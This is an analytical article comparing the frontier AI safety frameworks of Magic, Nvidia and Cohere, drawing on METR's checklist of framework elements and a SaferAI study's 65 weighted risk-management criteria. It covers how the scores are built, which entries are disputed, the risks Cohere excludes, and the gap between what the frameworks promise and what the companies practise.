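| Safeguards on deployment | 12 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | No | No | No |
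| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Drawing out a model's full ability in tests | 7 | No | No | No |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 | Yes | No | No |
| Accountability | 12 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Plans for updating the policy | 12 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Total | | 7 | 5 | 4 |

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft have all nine elements. Amazon has eight, xAI six and the South Korean company Naver five.

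The totals make the three firms look closer to the leaders than they are, because every framework includes deployment safeguards, accountability and plans for updates. Of the other six elements, Magic has four, Nvidia two and Cohere one. Cohere's is security for model weights, which a company with valuable software would want even if it weren't worried about dangerous models.

### Sixty-five weighted criteria

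Stelling and colleagues took their 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. On each criterion, a framework scores 0 percent if it doesn't mention the subject, 10 if it barely acknowledges it, 25 if it partly addresses it, 50 if it covers it moderately well, and 75, 90 or 100 for fuller treatment. A company that writes "we may consider" scores lower than one that writes "we will". Two researchers scored the frameworks first, and two others checked that the scoring was consistent across companies.

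The criteria fall into four areas, and each area makes up a quarter of the total:

- **Risk identification:** which dangers the company looks for, and whether it has worked out how each could lead to harm.
- **Risk analysis and evaluation:** how much risk the company will accept, and what measurements would show that a model had gone too far.
- **Risk treatment:** the safeguards, and the checks that they keep working.
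- **Risk governance:** who makes decisions, who can challenge them and who audits the result.

Within each area, Stelling and colleagues gave much more weight to the criteria they considered more important. Explaining why a risk is left out counts for half of a category that makes up 40 percent of risk identification, which is itself a quarter of the total score, so this criterion counts for 5 percent of the total. Giving priority to severe and probable risks counts for only 0.6 percent. Cohere scored 75 percent on that criterion, the highest of all twelve companies, but this adds less than half a point to its total.

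| Area | Nvidia | Magic | Cohere | Median of all twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 14% | 12% | 7% | 16% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 11% | 14% | 5% | 17% |
| Risk treatment | 14% | 8% | 12% | 21% |
| Risk governance | 23% | 10% | 7% | 20% |
| Overall | 16% | 11% | 8% | 18% |

The twelve companies' overall scores range from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic. One-point differences are not meaningful, because the study's main table and appendix differ by that much for several companies, though not for these three.

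Stelling and colleagues chose a deliberately ambitious standard that older industries took decades to reach, so a score of 34 percent is not the clear failure it would be in a school exam. They calculated that a framework with the best mark any company achieved on every criterion would score only 51 percent. Cohere's mark is low even on this scale, because an average of 8 percent means that its framework barely acknowledges the typical criterion.

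The same calculation for Nvidia, Magic and Cohere alone, using the marks in the appendix, gives roughly 21 percent. If the three firms copied one another's best passages, each would rise above the median and match Meta. Cohere would more than double its mark by adding only commitments that similar companies have already made.

Companies behind the frontier seem able to write good rules. On 24 of the 65 criteria, the highest mark belongs to a company outside the five that the study treats as leaders in capability (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). Nvidia, for example, has the highest mark for risk culture because it promises safety drills and builds risk awareness into engineers' daily work. Stelling and colleagues also offer a less flattering explanation, that companies behind the frontier can make ambitious promises because they are under less pressure to carry them out.

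G42 is the best example of a smaller company scoring well, coming third with 24 percent. However, the study discloses that SaferAI helped write G42's framework. This help may have improved the framework, but it may also have taught G42 what the markers would look for.

### Why Magic and Nvidia change places

Nvidia leads Magic by about 4.5 points in the SaferAI marks before rounding, and 3.25 of those points come from governance. Stelling and colleagues gave Nvidia 75 percent for its emergency procedures, 75 percent for tracking hazards, and 50 percent for having risk teams with the authority to intervene. METR covers most of this with a single element, accountability, which all twelve companies have.

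Magic benefits because METR's list has separate entries for thresholds and for the timing of tests. Its 50 percent threshold on LiveCodeBench also helps it in SaferAI's ratings, where it scores 25 percent for numerical thresholds, tied with Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon for the highest score. But that criterion makes up only about 2 percent of the total, so the most definite number in Magic's policy adds about half a percentage point to its overall score.

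Different weights would probably not change the order, and they matter less than the choice of criteria. If governance were left out, Nvidia would still lead Magic by 13 percent to 11. With the other areas weighted equally, Magic would overtake Nvidia only if risk analysis counted for more than 70 percent of the total.

Magic promises to halt development if its tests aren't ready, while Nvidia mentions pausing only in passing. Yet METR gives both a yes on pausing, and Stelling and colleagues give both 25 percent. Stelling and colleagues score whether a company will stop when its safeguards fall short. Magic's strongest promise is about missing tests, so it may have earned little credit.

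METR's list is more useful for finding out what a company must do once a model becomes dangerous, because more of its entries cover this. SaferAI's marks are more useful for judging whether anyone inside the company could raise concerns and be listened to. Nvidia could run excellent safety drills without having any rule that stops a release.

### Magic's missing condition for halting deployment

METR does not credit Magic with a condition for halting deployment, but its earlier comparison, from August 2024, suggests that METR could. In a footnote, METR wrote that Magic had committed not to deploy frontier coding models until it had evaluated them for dangerous capabilities and put safeguards in place. There is no sign that Magic has weakened the policy since.

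Whether Magic's framework includes this element depends on how strictly one reads METR's definition, which is a commitment to stop deploying models if worrying capabilities emerge before adequate safeguards are ready. A strict reader would say that Magic describes testing a model, adding safeguards and then releasing it, but doesn't state what result would block a release. Magic's promise also covers only models beyond the current frontier of coding.

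A more generous reading is that Magic's promise is a condition for release, whether or not it uses the word "halt", since a company that must have safeguards before release can't release without them. This seems the better reading, because METR accepts looser wording from other companies. It gives Naver a yes for writing that it "should" deploy systems only if their safeguards have proved effective, and OpenAI a yes although its leadership may accept any remaining risk. By that standard, Magic has eight elements, as many as Amazon.

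Two other entries could change. Nvidia's brief mention of a pause is weak support for a yes, and without that yes Nvidia would have four elements. If METR counted Cohere's rule against releasing a model that has got significantly worse, Cohere would have five.

| Reading | Magic | Nvidia | Cohere |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's entries | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| With the three disputed entries reversed | 8 | 4 | 5 |

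Magic leads on either reading, so that result is fairly reliable. The order of Nvidia and Cohere depends on two short passages, which is too little evidence for choosing a supplier.

### Cohere's excluded risks

Cohere loses marks for leaving out dangers that most other companies include, such as weapons of mass destruction and models that replicate themselves. It left these dangers out on purpose because it considers the research on them immature.

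Stelling and colleagues let a company exclude a risk if it supports the exclusion with academic research, its own published analysis or a review by outside experts. They give Cohere's explanation only 10 percent, objecting that Cohere doesn't indicate how it reached the decision or what would make it change its mind.

The second objection is strong. A company that excludes a risk because the evidence is weak should say what evidence would be enough to include it. Otherwise, the exclusion can last indefinitely. But 10 percent is the mark for barely acknowledging a subject, and Cohere gave a reason and linked to a research paper. Although Cohere misdescribed part of that paper, 25 percent, the mark for partly addressing the question, would have been reasonable.

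That change would raise Cohere's total by 0.75 points, still leaving it last. A mark of 50 would add 2 points and bring it level with Naver. A justification that scored above 50 could also earn credit under a neighbouring criterion, on how well the company covers the known risks, where Cohere also has only 10 percent. Without a good justification, excluding these risks lowers its score on both criteria.

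Magic scores zero for explaining exclusions because it doesn't say why it left out risks such as manipulation, so Cohere's scores are not simply a penalty for its honesty. Magic makes up for the zero by covering more of the risks, for which it scores 50 percent.

Disagreement about which dangers are real would explain some of Cohere's low marks for risk identification and analysis, but not its 7 percent for governance, the lowest of the twelve. Cohere could add an internal auditor, a risk committee and protection for whistleblowers without changing its view of catastrophic risk, because these measures are as useful against biased hiring software as against weapons.

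### Good text, bad rules and broken promises

Both comparisons measure what a company has written. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they check whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is any good. For example, the study calls Nvidia's hazard scoring system sophisticated and gives it 50 percent for setting priorities, although the formula can rank frequent factual errors above rare cases of help with a weapon. Cohere gets 75 percent on the same criterion for a process that excludes most catastrophes at the start.

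The marks also don't measure whether a company keeps its promises. Nvidia and Cohere each get 50 percent for promising to share evaluation results, while Magic gets zero because it makes no such promise. But Nvidia's main model card for Nemotron 3 Ultra has no hazard scores, and Cohere's card for Command A+ has no safety results. For these two models, the public has learned little more than it has from Magic.

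Stelling and colleagues give a similar example from xAI, which promised to share evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without a model card. The opposite error is also possible, since a company that tests its models carefully but writes little about it would get a low score in the study. Only an outside audit could correct that score.

California's Senate Bill 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large frontier developer violates its own framework, so a company's lawyers may well prefer wording that nobody can violate, even if it earns a low score. Public rankings give companies a reason to write firm promises instead, but neither incentive does much to ensure that companies keep them.

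The marks also don't depend on whether a trigger will ever take effect, so a framework that applies to no existing model can outscore one that a company uses every week. If Magic raised its LiveCodeBench threshold from 50 percent to 99, the policy would probably keep the same mark because it would still contain a numerical threshold, but it might never require another test. Nvidia gets 30 percent for its security measures, well above Cohere's 19 and Magic's 6, even though its firmest security promise covers only frontier models, which Nvidia says it isn't building.

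Scores can differ greatly when they also cover a company's conduct. AI Lab Watch, another scorecard, considers a company's wider safety practices as well as its framework. According to the study, it gives Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta only 5. Stelling and colleagues score the two almost equally, at 20 and 21, because Meta makes more explicit promises in its framework.

Length is a poor guide to these three firms' scores. METR ranks Magic first and SaferAI ranks Nvidia first, so page count cannot predict both rankings. Even an exact match with one ranking would be weak evidence, because three documents fall into a given order by chance one time in six. Extra pages help when they contain details that a criterion requires. Amazon wrote nearly three pages about its security systems and scored 74 percent for them, the highest mark of the twelve. Nvidia's framework is at least 14 pages long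 but does not state what test result would be too dangerous, and it loses marks for this in both comparisons.

### Companies without a mark, and marks that age

Cohere ranks last of the twelve companies in the table, but twenty companies signed the Seoul commitments. Stelling and colleagues list six that had published no framework, including Inflection and Mistral. IBM is on neither list, so its post about existing governance has no score. A reader of the table alone could conclude that Cohere did worse than Inflection, which published nothing. The table would be fairer if it put the companies without a framework at the bottom with a score of zero, since a company should not be able to avoid last place by failing to publish the framework it promised.

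The scores also apply only to the versions assessed. Anthropic's 34 percent is for a policy that it replaced in February 2026, after scoring had closed. The new policy no longer includes a promise to pause unilaterally. The scores for Magic, Nvidia and Cohere are less likely to be out of date, because none of the three appears to have published a new framework since the scoring.

The individual marks are more useful than the totals, and a gap that both organisations found is much stronger evidence than a difference of a few points overall. Stelling and colleagues gave Magic, Nvidia, Cohere, Naver and xAI zero for showing that their tests would try as hard as a real attacker to draw out a model's abilities. METR found no commitment to draw out a model's full ability in the same five frameworks. The gap should worry Nvidia and Cohere most, because they publish the weights of their best models.
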